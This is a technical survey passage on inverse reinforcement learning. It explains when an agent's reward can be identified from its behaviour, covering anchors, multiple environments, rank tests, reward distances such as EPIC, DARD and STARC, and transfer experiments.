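Economists have compared convenient anchors with alternatives, and some results are discouraging. *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) simulates firms that enter and leave a market. A firm pays an entry cost and a fixed operating cost, and receives a scrap value when it leaves. Data on these amounts are rare, so researchers usually set one of them to zero.

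Setting the fixed cost to zero when it is really positive makes staying in the market look more profitable than it is. The estimated entry costs and scrap values must then be high to explain why firms don't all enter and stay. The model still fits the data perfectly. But if the government subsidises a percentage of entry costs, the model exaggerates turnover because it predicts that firms will repeatedly enter and leave to profit from the subsidy. Setting the scrap value to zero instead makes the estimated entry costs too low, or even negative, and can reverse the predicted effect of the subsidy.

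Kalouptsidi and colleagues also used real data to test an anchor in an earlier model of American farmland, which had set some of the costs of switching between crops and other uses to zero. They treated the resale price of land as a measure of its value to the owner, estimated the costs again, and rejected the assumption that those costs were zero. Both versions of the model predicted the same long-run response to a lasting change in crop returns. But their predictions for higher replanting costs, which a fertiliser tax might cause, differed even in direction.

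Resale prices are useful here because they measure V, the part of the model that behaviour does not determine. However, the test assumes that market prices reflect what the land is worth to the people making the decisions.

### Choosing the simplest reward

Another approach is to pick the simplest of the compatible rewards. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) does this for tasks with a deadline, where the reward can change over time and the observer can choose the value function freely at every time step.

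One of their methods finds the reward that changes at the fewest time steps. It works backwards from the deadline and extends each period of constant reward as far as the behaviour allows. They prove that this finds the minimum number of changes in polynomial time. The other method looks for rewards that combine as few features as possible, and the features need not be specified in advance. This requires minimising the rank of a matrix, which is hard, so they use a convex approximation. They report that, in grid worlds, the recovered rewards were easier to interpret and transferred better than those of existing methods.

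The fewest-changes rule suits an agent whose goals seldom change, but doesn't remove all the ambiguity by itself. Shaping with a potential that stays the same over time adds the same reward function at every step, so it creates no extra changes. The paper's setting excludes such shaping by fixing the value at the deadline to zero. If the final payoff were unknown, the rule would leave one free number per state, as before. For an agent with no deadline and an unchanging reward, the rule removes none of the ambiguity.

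The few-features rule works only if the agent's rewards at different times are mixtures of a few patterns. Even then, the observer shouldn't conclude much from individual features, because many different sets of features can produce the same rewards.

Choosing the simplest reward can also select the wrong one. On the three-state line, the wrongly anchored reward has three zeros among its seven entries, while the true reward has none. If the observer shifts the true reward by a constant so that state 2 earns 0, it also has three zeros, so counting zeros would at best produce a tie.

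### Normalisations and restrictions

An observer may set the reward for staying to zero as a *normalisation* or as a *restriction*. A normalisation is a convention for picking one of the compatible rewards, with no claim that the agent really receives zero. A restriction does make that claim, which could be false. The equations are the same in both cases, but only a true restriction justifies using the reward under new dynamics.

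The case for normalising is that many questions have the same answer under every compatible reward. Kang calls the anchor assumption "a *normalization*, not a restriction" because it doesn't limit which preferences the model can represent. That is correct for explaining behaviour in the original environment and for predicting responses to some changes. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that the data determine how an agent would respond if its payoffs changed by amounts known in advance, or if it lost one of its actions and the others worked as before. An observer who asks only these questions gains nothing by claiming to know the true reward, and a false claim could do harm. For example, *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* uses its log-policy reward to estimate how much an agent's total reward would change if a platform withdrew an option.

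For changes to the dynamics, the anchor usually matters. Kalouptsidi and colleagues give a test that uses only the transition probabilities. Let P_a be the transition matrix for action a, and P_0 the matrix for the anchor action. If the change affects only the dynamics, the predicted behaviour is the same for every choice of anchor rewards exactly when

(I − γP_a)(I − γP_0)⁻¹

is the same before and after the change, for every action a. If the anchor is staying put and still works, P_0 is the identity matrix, so any change to the transition probabilities of another action fails the test.

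In that case, the observer needs a restriction that is true. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how to transfer a reward between environments, for example from a test track to city streets. They say that their anchor policy "only selects one reward from an equivalence class", and then treat the selected reward as the one that both environments share. The three-state example shows that choosing an anchor by convention is not enough to justify the second step. If the anchor is false, the predicted behaviour can be wrong no matter how much data the observer has or how good the estimator is.

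The state-only restriction is useful because it supports transfer and because behaviour can sometimes contradict it. On the three-state line, it allows the two checks described earlier. An anchor, which fixes the reward of one action in each state, allows no checks there because the four remaining rewards can fit any behaviour. But if actions carry their own penalties, the state-only restriction is false, and there may be too little data for the checks to reveal this. In that case, an observer who can measure the reward of one action in every state would do better with the anchor.

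Some restrictions are real claims about the agent but can't be tested with its behaviour. In his 1987 model of bus maintenance, the economist John Rust assumed that replacing an engine costs the same at any mileage and that a new engine costs nothing to run. These assumptions give exactly as many constraints as free numbers, so the model can fit any pattern of replacements. Kalouptsidi and colleagues point out that the replacement cost might depend on mileage, because the old engine may have some resale value. Checking this would require prices for used engines rather than more replacement records.

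## Using behaviour from several environments

An observer without a trustworthy anchor may be able to watch the same agent in a second environment. Values depend on what the agent can reach, so they change when the environment changes. If the reward stays the same, recordings from the second environment give new equations about it.

### One reward, several value functions

With K environments numbered i = 1 to K, the identity holds in each:

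L_i(x,y) = q(x) + γV_i(y) − V_i(x)

Every environment has its own value function, but they all share q. To fit them together, the observer should:

1. Record the baseline in every environment, using the same method each time.
2. Record the agent in every environment, once it has had time to adapt.
3. Estimate each L_i separately, with its own correction for how often the agent and the baseline visit each state.
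4. Fit one q and K value functions by minimising the total squared error, Σ_i Σ [q(x) + γV_i(y) − V_i(x) − L̂_i(x,y)]².

The recovered q is relative to the baseline, so if the baseline is uncontrolled physics in one environment and a random policy in another, the two may not share a q even if the agent's goals are the same. The visitation term also differs between environments, so leaving it in would add a different error to the reward recovered from each.

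LogReg-IRL can do the same fit with one subnetwork for q and a separate value network for each environment. OptV is less convenient because it fits only values, so it would need a nonlinear constraint to make all K value functions imply the same reward.

### What the environments leave free

Suppose two solutions fit all the log ratios, and their rewards differ by e and their value functions by d_i. As with one environment, d_i must have a single value, D_i(x), on all the successors of x in environment i. The identity then requires

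e(x) = d_i(x) − γD_i(x) for every i

So a change in the reward goes undetected only if the observer could not detect it from any one environment alone. To count these changes, the observer can build a matrix with one column for each q(x) and each V_i(x), and one row for each possible transition in each environment. The number of free constants, including the usual one, is the number of columns minus the rank.

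This condition depends on the successor sets but not the baseline probabilities, so the second environment has to change which moves are possible. The observer can count the free constants to compare candidate environments before recording any behaviour.

### Two environments that work only together

Environment A is the ring, where states 0 and 2 lead to {1, 3} and states 1 and 3 lead to {0, 2}. In environment B, states 0 and 1 lead to {2, 3}, and states 2 and 3 lead to {0, 1}. Each environment has two classes, so neither alone determines the reward.

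In A, d_A equals a on the even states and b on the odd states. The reward change e is therefore a − γb on even states and b − γa on odd states, so e(0) = e(2) and e(1) = e(3). In B, the classes are {0, 1} and {2, 3}, and the same argument gives e(0) = e(1) and e(2) = e(3). Together, these equations imply that e is the same in all four states. Then a − γb = b − γa, or (1 + γ)(a − b) = 0, so a = b and d_A is constant. The same step shows that d_B is constant.

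For example, let the true reward be 1 in state 0 and zero elsewhere, with γ = 0.9, β = 1 and a baseline that assigns equal probability to both successors.

| Environment | From | To | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 or 2 | 1 or 3 | 0 |
| A | 1 or 3 | 0 | 0.352 |
| A | 1 or 3 | 2 | −0.548 |
| B | 0 or 1 | 2 or 3 | 0 |
| B | 2 or 3 | 0 | 0.352 |
| B | 2 or 3 | 1 | −0.548 |

In A, the two nonzero ratios differ by 0.9, so V_A(0) exceeds V_A(2) by 1. States 0 and 2 have the same successors and the same log ratios, so their rewards must also differ by 1. Similarly, states 1 and 3 must have equal rewards. A doesn't determine the difference in reward between an even state and an odd one. In B, the reward in state 0 exceeds the reward in state 1 by 1, and states 2 and 3 have equal rewards. Up to a constant, only the true rewards satisfy all four statements. With A alone, the penalties had given a reward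 of 0.40 in state 0 and −0.60 in state 2.

### Theorems for agents that choose actions

When an agent chooses actions, changing the transition probabilities can help separate reward from shaping terms, even if the possible moves stay the same. Cao and colleagues' theorem about two discount factors also covers two environments with different transition probabilities, again provided that the pair is value-distinguishing.

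That condition is hard to check because it refers to all possible functions. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives an equivalent rank test. Let P¹_a and P²_a be the transition matrices for action a in the two environments. The test uses a matrix with one row of blocks per action, containing I − γ₁P¹_a and I − γ₂P²_a side by side. With n states, the two experts determine the reward up to a constant exactly when this matrix has rank 2n − 1. For K experts, the test uses a larger matrix, and the required rank is Kn − 1.

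The paper applied the test to random transition matrices with 18 states and five actions, and all 100 draws had the required rank of 35. It also tested a more realistic case, a grid of 100 squares where the two environments differed only in how noisy the moves were (0.4 and 0.2). This pair also passed, and the recovered reward matched the true one up to a constant.

No number of experts is enough to separate the reward from the shaping terms if part of the state, such as the weather or the day of the week, evolves independently of the rest of the state and the agent's actions.

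However, an observer may not need the full reward. The paper proves that any reward fitting two experts gives optimal behaviour in a third environment exactly when an expert there would reveal nothing more about the reward. Its experiment used a windy grid where the wind direction was part of the state. The reward was never unique, but after four experts with different wind distributions, further experts revealed nothing more about it. A policy trained on the recovered reward was then optimal under a new wind distribution.

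In an investment model with 400 states, productivity shocks were outside the firm's control and the rank was 552 instead of 799. The recovered reward still predicted the firm's behaviour under a different level of uncertainty. Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of three known features (sales, remaining capital and investment) determined it completely, with no free constant.

All these tests assume exact transition matrices. For estimated matrices, each with an error of at most ε in the spectral norm, the paper requires the second-smallest singular value to exceed ε√(2m) times the larger discount factor, where m is the number of actions. With four actions and γ = 0.9, this threshold is about 2.5ε. Passing this test shows that the true matrix has the required rank, but the reward estimate can still be poor.

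### When a second environment adds almost nothing

*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example with two states and two actions where the rank test passes but the estimate is useless. The true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0, and γ is 0.9. In the first environment, the next state is state 0 with probability 0.75, whatever the agent does. In the second, that probability is 0.25, except that one action in state 0 raises it to 0.25 + δ.

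The pair passes for any positive δ. But if δ is 0.01, the agent chooses the special action in state 0 about 49.8% of the time, and an agent with the opposite reward would choose it about 50.2% of the time. An observer would need roughly 50,000 recorded choices in state 0 for that gap to reach two standard errors.

With less data, the observer could easily end up with the opposite reward. Suppose they use it in a new environment where the agent can stay in state 0 or move to state 1, but can't leave state 1. (The paper's printed formula for this environment swaps the two states, but its reported loss matches this version.) The true agent would move from state 0 to state 1 with probability 0.79 per step. Under the opposite reward, the probability is 0.04, which lowers the discounted value by 4.81, averaged over the two starting states.

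The two environments hide nearly the same reward changes, even though the usual probability of reaching state 0 is 0.75 in one and 0.25 in the other. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure this similarity with *principal angles*, which generalise the angle between two lines to subspaces of any dimension. In each environment, the hidden reward changes form a subspace. All these subspaces contain the constants, so the first principal angle is always zero. The second, θ, shows how close the subspaces come to sharing another direction. The rank test checks only whether θ is zero.

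In the state-only example, environment A hides changes proportional to (1, −1, 1, −1), and B hides changes proportional to (1, 1, −1, −1), apart from constants. These directions are perpendicular, so θ is 90°, the best possible value.

The angle affects the error through simple geometry. Suppose each environment confines the reward to a strip with a half-width of w. Two crossing strips leave an error of up to w/sin(θ/2), which is 1.4w at 90° and 57w at 2°. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use this to prove that if both experts are within ε̂ of optimal under the recovered reward, the loss in any new environment is at most

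ε̂ / [ησ sin²(θ/2)]

where η and σ depend on the decision problem and on how random the expert is.

For the usual entropy bonus, this bound is far too loose for numerical estimates. With γ = 0.9, two actions, rewards between −1 and 1, and a bonus weight of 1, the product of just two of the bound's factors is about 2 × 10¹². The angle is more useful for comparing pairs of environments. An observer can calculate it from the transition matrices with a singular value decomposition, and small errors in the matrices cause only proportionate errors in its sine.

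Experiments tested the idea in a grid where wind sometimes pushed the agent one square further. One expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind, and each provided between 1,000 and a million demonstrations. Stronger winds increased the angle, brought the recovered reward closer to the true one, and improved transfer both to a south wind and to a windless grid with rearranged controls.

With log ratios in the linearly solvable model, the hidden changes depend only on which transitions are possible, so the angle does not distinguish rare transitions from common ones.

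### Choosing where to watch

If demonstrations are hard to collect but environments are easy to alter, the observer can choose which environment to collect the next demonstration in. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an algorithm for making this choice, with a guarantee on transfer. Their example is a robotics laboratory, where changing an object's weight or friction takes little effort but each demonstration needs a skilled operator.

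They assume a finite list of environments with known dynamics, a fixed number of steps per demonstration, and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. They also assume that the expert is optimal apart from a known amount of randomness, the equivalent of β.

For each environment P, the algorithm calculates an information matrix H_P, which shows how strongly the expert's behaviour there would respond to small changes in the reward weights. Directions that behaviour can't reveal, such as potential shaping, have zero information. If H is the total from the demonstrations so far, the value of another visit to P is

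g(P) = max over v of (vᵀH_P v) / (vᵀHv)

where v ranges over the directions that at least one environment on the list can reveal. A large g(P) means that P is informative about something the earlier demonstrations barely covered.

H_P depends on the unknown reward, so the algorithm starts with a warm-up that visits every environment in turn. It then repeatedly estimates the reward, visits the environment with the largest estimated g(P), and adds the new demonstrations.

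Villin and colleagues prove that, after a long enough warm-up, the worst loss across the listed environments shrinks in proportion to 1/N, up to logarithmic factors, where N is the total number of demonstrations. The rate depends on the number of independent reward directions the environments reveal, not the number of environments. For a method that visits every environment in turn, their bound grows with the length of the list because the method keeps returning to redundant environments. For an environment not on the list, the bound has an extra term for reward directions that no listed environment reveals, and more demonstrations can't reduce this term.

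The experiments tested the algorithm on random environments with 20 states and five actions. After 100 demonstrations from a set of ten environments, they measured the worst loss across 1,000 new ones. Some sets contained environments that all differed from one another to a similar degree, while the rest mixed near-duplicates with unusual environments.

| Method | Loss × 100, evenly different set | Loss × 100, uneven set |
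|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Earlier environment-design method | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| One environment only | 18.18 | 24.36 |

In sets where the environments differed evenly, using several environments mattered much more than choosing carefully among them. Active choice helped more in the uneven sets.

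The largest reduction in demonstrations came on a set of 100 small mazes, where active choice needed 20 to reach the loss that visiting the mazes in turn reached with 100. However, the version that achieved this had no warm-up, and the guarantee doesn't cover it. The two-phase version, which used a third of its budget on the warm-up, caught up after about 60 demonstrations.

The algorithm often chose mazes whose goals were unreachable. An expert in such a maze moves at random, which shows that all the reachable squares have the same reward. An observer who kept only successful demonstrations would lose this information.

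These simulations were small, and their experts behaved exactly as the model assumes. The algorithm also has to solve for optimal behaviour in every environment it has used, so larger problems would need approximations that Villin and colleagues haven't tested.

### Is it really the same reward?

All of these methods assume that the agent has the same reward in every environment. To test this, the observer can fit the model to each environment separately and then to all of them together. If the separate fits are good but the joint fit is bad, the environments differ in something that the model assumes they share.

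In the A and B example, suppose the agent prefers state 0 in A but state 2 in B. Each environment still has a state reward that fits perfectly, but no single reward fits both. A implies that q(0) = q(2) + 1 and q(1) = q(3), while B implies that q(0) = q(1) and q(2) = q(3) + 1. Combining the two equations that contain q(2) gives q(0) = q(3) + 2, but combining the two that contain q(1) gives q(0) = q(3).

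A bad joint fit doesn't prove that the agent's goals changed. If β were twice as large in B, B would imply that q(0) exceeds q(1) by 2 instead of 1, which also contradicts A.

A wrong discount factor can have the same effect, because it adds a multiple of V_i to the reward and V_i differs between environments. In the three-state line and its rearranged version, the true γ is 0.9. If the observer assumes 0.5, the inferred reward of state 2 exceeds that of state 1 by 1.19 in the original line and by 0.20 in the rearranged one. The two agree only at the true γ, so behaviour from two environments with the same reward can identify a discount factor that behaviour from one could not. This fails in A and B, where a wrong γ multiplies all the reward differences by the same number and the joint fit remains perfect.

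A joint fit can also match the behaviour in both environments when the reward differs between them. Suppose the agent in B gets an extra reward of 1 in states 1 and 3. The joint fit then gives rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 1, which are correct for B but not for A. These rewards still fit the behaviour in A, because adding a constant to the rewards of the odd states doesn't change behaviour there.

Two environments that pass the rank test provide n(m − 2) + 1 checks when the reward can depend on the action, where n is the number of states and m is the number of actions. With two actions, they provide only one check, regardless of the number of states. The random environments with 18 states and five actions provided 55 checks.

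Small departures from the model matter more when the reward changes that behaviour doesn't reveal are similar across environments. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour allow each expert's behaviour to differ slightly from what the shared reward implies, by an amount ε_mis. With K experts, this adds 2Kε_mis to ε̂, and the bound divides the sum by sin²(θ/2). More data can't remove this error. An agent whose reward varies slightly between environments would have the same effect.

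An agent that hasn't noticed a change in the environment can be especially misleading. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues, 2022) proves that for any change in the dynamics, some change in the reward exactly cancels it, leaving the optimal behaviour as it was. Suppose an engineer swaps the wiring of the two buttons in the warm and cold rooms, and the agent keeps pressing the old warm button 63.2% of the time. Under their formula, the same behaviour is optimal if the reward for pressing that button rises by 0.54 and the reward for pressing the other falls by 0.54.

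If the reward can depend on the action, the earlier alternative reward, 0.54 for pressing the old warm button and 0 for pressing the other, fits both recordings. This pair of environments passes the rank test, so any other shared reward that fits differs from this one only by an added constant. The observer would conclude that the agent likes the button, when it likes the warm room and hasn't learned about the swap.

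A state-only fit would expose the problem, because the first recording implies that the warm room is better by 1 and the second implies that it is worse by 1. The observer could also keep recording, since an agent that likes the warm room should eventually switch buttons, while one that likes the button has no reason to.

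## Testing whether the recovered reward transfers

The most direct way to find out whether a recovered reward is right is to use it somewhere new. The observer holds back an environment with different transitions, which played no part in the fit, and then:

1. records the baseline there, using the same method as before
2. fixes the recovered reward, along with γ, β and any constant, before looking at the agent's behaviour there
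3. discards the old value function and solves the Bellman equation again for the new dynamics
4. compares the predicted behaviour with the agent's.

A good score for step 4 is the average log probability that the prediction gives to the agent's recorded moves. Experimenters who know the true reward, as in a simulation, can instead measure *regret*, which is how much less true reward a policy earns if it optimises the recovered reward rather than the true one. Villin and colleagues use the largest regret across a set of environments, because a reward can transfer well to most of them and badly to one.

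For example, take the warm and cold rooms again, with buttons that always work, γ = 0.9 and β = 1. The agent's true reward is 1 higher in the warm room. A rival reward gives 0.9 for pressing the warm button and nothing for being in either room. Under either reward, the agent would press the warm button 71% of the time. An engineer then swaps the wiring, and the agent has time to learn the new buttons. The table shows the average log probability of its moves.

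| Prediction based on | Original wiring | Swapped wiring |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the warm room | −0.60 | −0.60 |
| Reward for the warm button | −0.60 | −0.98 |
| A coin toss | −0.69 | −0.69 |

The button reward predicts worse than chance with the swapped wiring, but it ties with the other reward under the original wiring because the two differ only by potential shaping. A good fit in the original environment, even on held-out recordings, is therefore no evidence that the reward is free of value terms.

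### Choosing the new environment

The test is informative only if the candidate rewards lead to different behavior in the new environment. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, give an example with two rewards on a three-by-three grid. If moves always succeed, both rewards have the same best policy. If the agent sometimes slips, the best policy under one of them takes a detour with a penalty of 1 to stay away from a cliff with a penalty of 4. Testing on a slippery floor would therefore distinguish the two rewards, while changing the starting square might not.

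The observer can calculate each candidate's predictions before recording any moves, and use them to work out how much data the test needs. On the rearranged three-state line, the reward fitted with a discount factor of 0.5 gives a probability of 0.43 that the agent moves from state 2 to state 1, while the true probability is 0.56. About 60 recorded moves out of state 2 would make that gap two standard errors wide. Distinguishing the reward fitted with a discount factor of 0.99 from the true one would take more than 1,300 moves.

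Comparing the score with two baselines also helps. The first is the agent's old policy, which can be reused without any reward. If it predicts the new behaviour as well as the recovered reward does, the test was too easy. The second is a reward fitted to recordings from the new environment, which shows roughly how good a prediction could be.

### Distances between rewards

Testing a reward by training a policy on it is slow, and the result also depends on the training algorithm. Gleave and colleagues point out that a correct reward can fail the test because the algorithm failed to optimise it. They propose comparing the recovered reward directly with the true one, using a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison).

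EPIC first converts each reward R(x,a,y) to a standard form:

C(x,a,y) = R(x,a,y) + E[γR(y,A,S′) − R(x,A,S′) − γR(S,A,S′)]

Here the action A and the states S and S′ are drawn independently at random. If R contains a shaping term γΦ(y) − Φ(x), the averages contain the same term with the opposite sign, and the two cancel. EPIC then measures the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen set of transitions, called the *coverage distribution*. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping, a constant and a positive scale. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) notes that EPIC is a pseudometric because different rewards can have a distance of zero.

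Because EPIC ignores shaping, it can't show whether an observer has split the log ratio correctly. An observer who skipped the split and used q(x) + γV(y) − V(x) as the reward would get a perfect score of 0. That score wouldn't reflect any problems caused by storing the reward by button or using it with a different discount factor.

EPIC can even give a perfect score to a reward that depends on the button pressed rather than the room reached. In the two-room example, the standard form of the room reward is 0.45 if the next room is warm and −0.45 if it is cold. The standard form of the button reward is 0.45 for the warm button and −0.45 for the cold one. With the original wiring, these agree on every transition, so the distance is 0. After the wiring is swapped, an agent with the button reward goes to the wrong room. If the coverage distribution instead pairs buttons with next rooms at random,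 the correlation between the two rewards is 0 and the distance is 0.71.

Gleave and colleagues prove a regret bound that accounts for this. It holds in an unseen environment only if the coverage distribution includes every transition that the optimal policies make there. Coverage from the original wiring never includes the warm button leading to the cold room, so the bound doesn't apply. Even with uniform coverage, the bound is very loose. In the two rooms, a distance of 0.01 guarantees only that the loss is below about 9, which is the largest possible loss.

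They also designed a reward called Mirage to make such distances fail. It matches the true reward everywhere in a maze except near one spot, where it is higher than at the goal. When the coverage came from an expert, who never goes near that spot, the distance between Mirage and the true reward was 0.00005, the same as their estimate of the distance between the true reward and itself. Policies trained on Mirage scored −30.4 in the original maze and −29.1 in a maze with the wall moved, compared with −5.2 and −6.6 for policies trained on the true reward. When the coverage mixed expert and random behaviour, the distance rose to 0.397.

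### Distances that use the dynamics

Broad coverage creates a different problem for learned rewards because EPIC's averages include physically impossible moves, such as a robot teleporting across a room, and a neural network's output for those moves is arbitrary. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) introduces the dynamics-aware reward distance (DARD), which replaces EPIC's random next states with ones drawn from a model of the environment.

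In one test of the EPIC and DARD reward distances, an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding bouncing balls. Policies did well when trained on the output of a network that had learned to reproduce a shaped version of the true reward. EPIC gave the network a distance of 0.69 from the true reward, while DARD gave 0.03. In another test, with a simulated robot arm, policies trained on a reward learned from preferences earned 32.8, and those trained on a reward learned by regression earned 82.3. EPIC put the preference reward closer to the true reward (0.165 against 0.182), while DARD correctly put the regression reward closer (0.050 against 0.064).

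DARD assumes that the dynamics will stay much the same, but a transfer test changes them, so the observer has to calculate DARD with the new environment's transitions. In the two rooms, DARD is 0 with the original wiring and 1, its maximum, with the swapped wiring. The new transitions may again be unlike any the reward network saw in training, but a policy trained in the new environment would then be trained on the same unreliable rewards. Wulfe and colleagues also found that DARD works poorly when neighbouring transitions all have similar rewards, as with a smooth reward and short time steps, because noise in the learned reward then dominates the comparison.

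*STARC* (2023) describes a family of distances that use the dynamics and have stronger guarantees. If a policy is changed in a way that improves it under the recovered reward, the worst loss this could cause under the true reward has an upper bound that shrinks with the distance. Skalse and Abate explain that there is also a lower bound, so a large distance means the worst-case loss is also large. EPIC provides neither bound in this sense, because its guarantee covers only optimal policies. In *STARC*'s experiments, STARC distances tracked worst-case regret more closely than EPIC or DARD.

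No distance between rewards can give a useful lower bound on loss in every environment. Gleave and colleagues give the example of an environment where the next state is random whatever the agent does, so all policies get the same return and even a completely wrong reward causes no loss. STARC's bounds therefore apply only to the dynamics used in the calculation, and an observer testing transfer has to recalculate the distance for the new environment.

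With people or animals, there is no true reward to measure the distance from. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods or from different data, reasoning that a reward is more likely to be correct if several methods arrive at it. This works only if the methods make different mistakes. Two methods that assume the same wrong discount factor could agree closely on a wrong reward. For people and animals, predicting behaviour in a new environment is a better test.

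### People balancing poles

In *Inverse reinforcement learning by density ratio estimation*, Uchibe and Doya report a test of that kind with people. Seven subjects moved a base horizontally and vertically to swing up a pole and balance it. Each had 15 trials with a 73 cm pole and 15 with a 29 cm pole. Two subjects never managed the task, so the analysis covered the other five.

The six-dimensional state consisted of the pole's angle, the base's two coordinates and the speed of each. The baseline came from a random policy and was the same for all subjects. Each dataset contained 300 transitions. Uchibe and Doya estimated a cost function for each subject and pole, solved for the optimal behaviour under that cost, and calculated the probability of a separate set of test transitions under that behaviour.

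The patent reports this comparison for two subjects. Subject 4's behaviour with the long pole was best predicted by the cost estimated from the same subject's other long-pole data, which is sensible but isn't evidence of transfer, because the pole was the same. For subject 7, the long-pole cost gave the best predictions for both poles. It predicted short-pole behaviour better than the cost estimated from the short pole itself, which is evidence of transfer, though from only one person. Subject 5, who did badly with the short pole, had noticeably different estimated costs for the two poles, but the patent gives no prediction results for this subject.

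The patent doesn't report a comparison with simply reusing the subject's long-pole behaviour, which would have made the result more convincing. Changing the pole's length also leaves some errors hidden. Over a short time step, the next positions depend almost entirely on the current positions and speeds, whatever the pole's length. The cost could therefore contain the same undetectable function of position as the cart's reward did, without changing the predictions for either pole. To expose such an error, the experimenters would have to change how speeds turn into positions, for example by making the base move twice as far as the subject's hand.

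### Adversarial rewards in new mazes and bodies

Fu and colleagues tested whether rewards learned by AIRL would transfer. In their random 16-state environments, they compared a reward that could depend only on the state with one that could also depend on the action. Under a new transition matrix, the state-only reward led to optimal performance, while the state-action reward did only slightly better than acting at random.

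The next experiments used two continuous tasks. In one, the agent had to steer a point through a maze to a goal, and the gap in the wall moved to the other side for the test. Only the state-only version of AIRL consistently reached the goal. The state-action methods rewarded the agent for taking its old path, which was now blocked.

In the other task, a simulated four-legged "ant" learned to run, and the test used an ant whose two front legs were shrunk and disabled. With a policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward, the ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, scoring 130.3, well below the 315.5 from training on the true reward. With the alternatives to AIRL, the ant didn't move forwards at all. Reusing a policy from GAIL, an imitation method that doesn't recover a reward, scored −58.8. GAN-GCL, an adversarial method that classifies whole trajectories, scored −44.8 with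 a state-action reward and −43.4 with a state-only one. Restricting the reward to states didn't help GAN-GCL because the method had performed poorly even in the original task.

Comparing performance without transfer would have favored the state-action version of AIRL, which is the wrong one for transfer. On an imitation benchmark with an ordinary ant, it scored 1,238.6, while the state-only version scored 1,089.3.

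Gleave and colleagues later repeated the maze test with their own AIRL rewards and got a much worse result. They trained policies from scratch on each reward, in the original maze and the one with the moved wall, and averaged the true scores over nine runs.

| Reward used for training | Original maze | Moved wall |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | −5.5 | −6.3 |
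| Learned from preferences | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, state-only | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state-action | −30.7 | −29.0 |

The AIRL rewards failed even in the original maze, so the change in dynamics can't explain the failure. Yet the policies AIRL had trained alongside those rewards scored −5.4 and −5.1 there, about as well as policies trained on the true reward. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the learned rewards were reasonable on the transitions those policies made, but not on those a new policy makes while still learning. An observer should therefore use the learned reward to train a new policy from scratch in the original environment before trying a new environment.

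Zhang and colleagues cite three reports of poor transfer by other researchers, from 2020 and 2022. In their paper on random matrices, they attribute poor transfer to the training algorithm. To support this explanation, they reran AIRL on three pairs of mazes and two altered ants, one with disabled legs and one with legs twice the normal length. They used either PPO, which learns only from its current policy's behaviour, or SAC, which also reuses older experience.

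Learning the reward with PPO and then training the new policy with SAC worked nearly as well as training on the true reward in all five tests. Rewards learned with SAC transferred poorly whichever algorithm trained the new policy. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the extra variance from learning on older experience. Using PPO in both stages worked in the simplest maze but did clearly worse than PPO followed by SAC elsewhere, even though the rewards were learned the same way. A bad score in the new environment can therefore come from the second training stage. Training on the true reward with the same algorithm, where possible, would show whether this is the cause.

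A state-only AIRL reward can transfer, but whether it does depends heavily on how the training is done. The successful tests also don't require very accurate reward values. Any reward that is clearly highest at the goal will get an agent through a maze, even if it has errors that would matter to an agent choosing between several moderately good places.

### Estimating the reward and planning together

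Even with the right assumptions, a reward estimated from limited data will contain errors, and planning in the new environment can magnify them. Hao and colleagues study how this happens when an observer has expert recordings from a source environment and ordinary transition data from a target environment. As before, an anchor policy selects the reward, which gives one linear equation for V in each source state.

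The usual approach, called *modular*, solves these equations first, calculates the reward from V, and then plans in the target as if the reward were exact. In practice the fitted V doesn't quite satisfy the equations. This mismatch, or *residual*, causes an error in V and therefore in the reward, and the target's Bellman equation adds up the reward error over all future steps. The resulting error in the target is first-order in the residual, so halving the residual roughly halves the error.

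The *coupled* approach solves the source and target equations together. A simple equation, s = 1 + 0.9s, shows why this helps. Its solution is 10, but suppose the fitting procedure stops at 9.8. The right-hand side is then 9.82, so the residual is 0.02. A modular method would pass 9.8 on uncorrected, which is too low by 0.2. But dividing the residual by 1 − 0.9 gives this error of 0.2, and adding it to 9.8 gives exactly 10.

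Hao and colleagues show that solving the two sets of equations jointly builds the same kind of correction into the target equation. Near the solution, the first-order effect of the source residual cancels, leaving only smaller ones. The correction can't fix errors in the estimated source transitions. If the observer had estimated the 0.9 as 0.89, the corrected answer would be 9.09. It also can't fix a false anchor. Because the coupled problem is larger, Hao and colleagues don't claim that solving the equations jointly does better on every finite dataset.

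They compared the approaches in a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 patient states and eight treatment combinations. The target environment differed from the source in its clinical dynamics, discount factor and weight on randomness. The anchor was no treatment. They also tested a variant, coupled-offset, that starts from the modular solution and learns a correction to it. The table shows results for 2,500 source episodes, 25,000 target episodes and the lowest weight on randomness, averaged over ten datasets with ten training runs each.

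| | Modular | Coupled | Coupled-offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error in target action values | 5.41 | 3.17 | 3.26 |
| Squared error in target state values | 83.4 | 6.7 | 6.4 |
| Squared error in the reward | 5.6 | 4.8 | 18.6 |
| Regret in the target | 0.171 | 0.168 | 0.168 |

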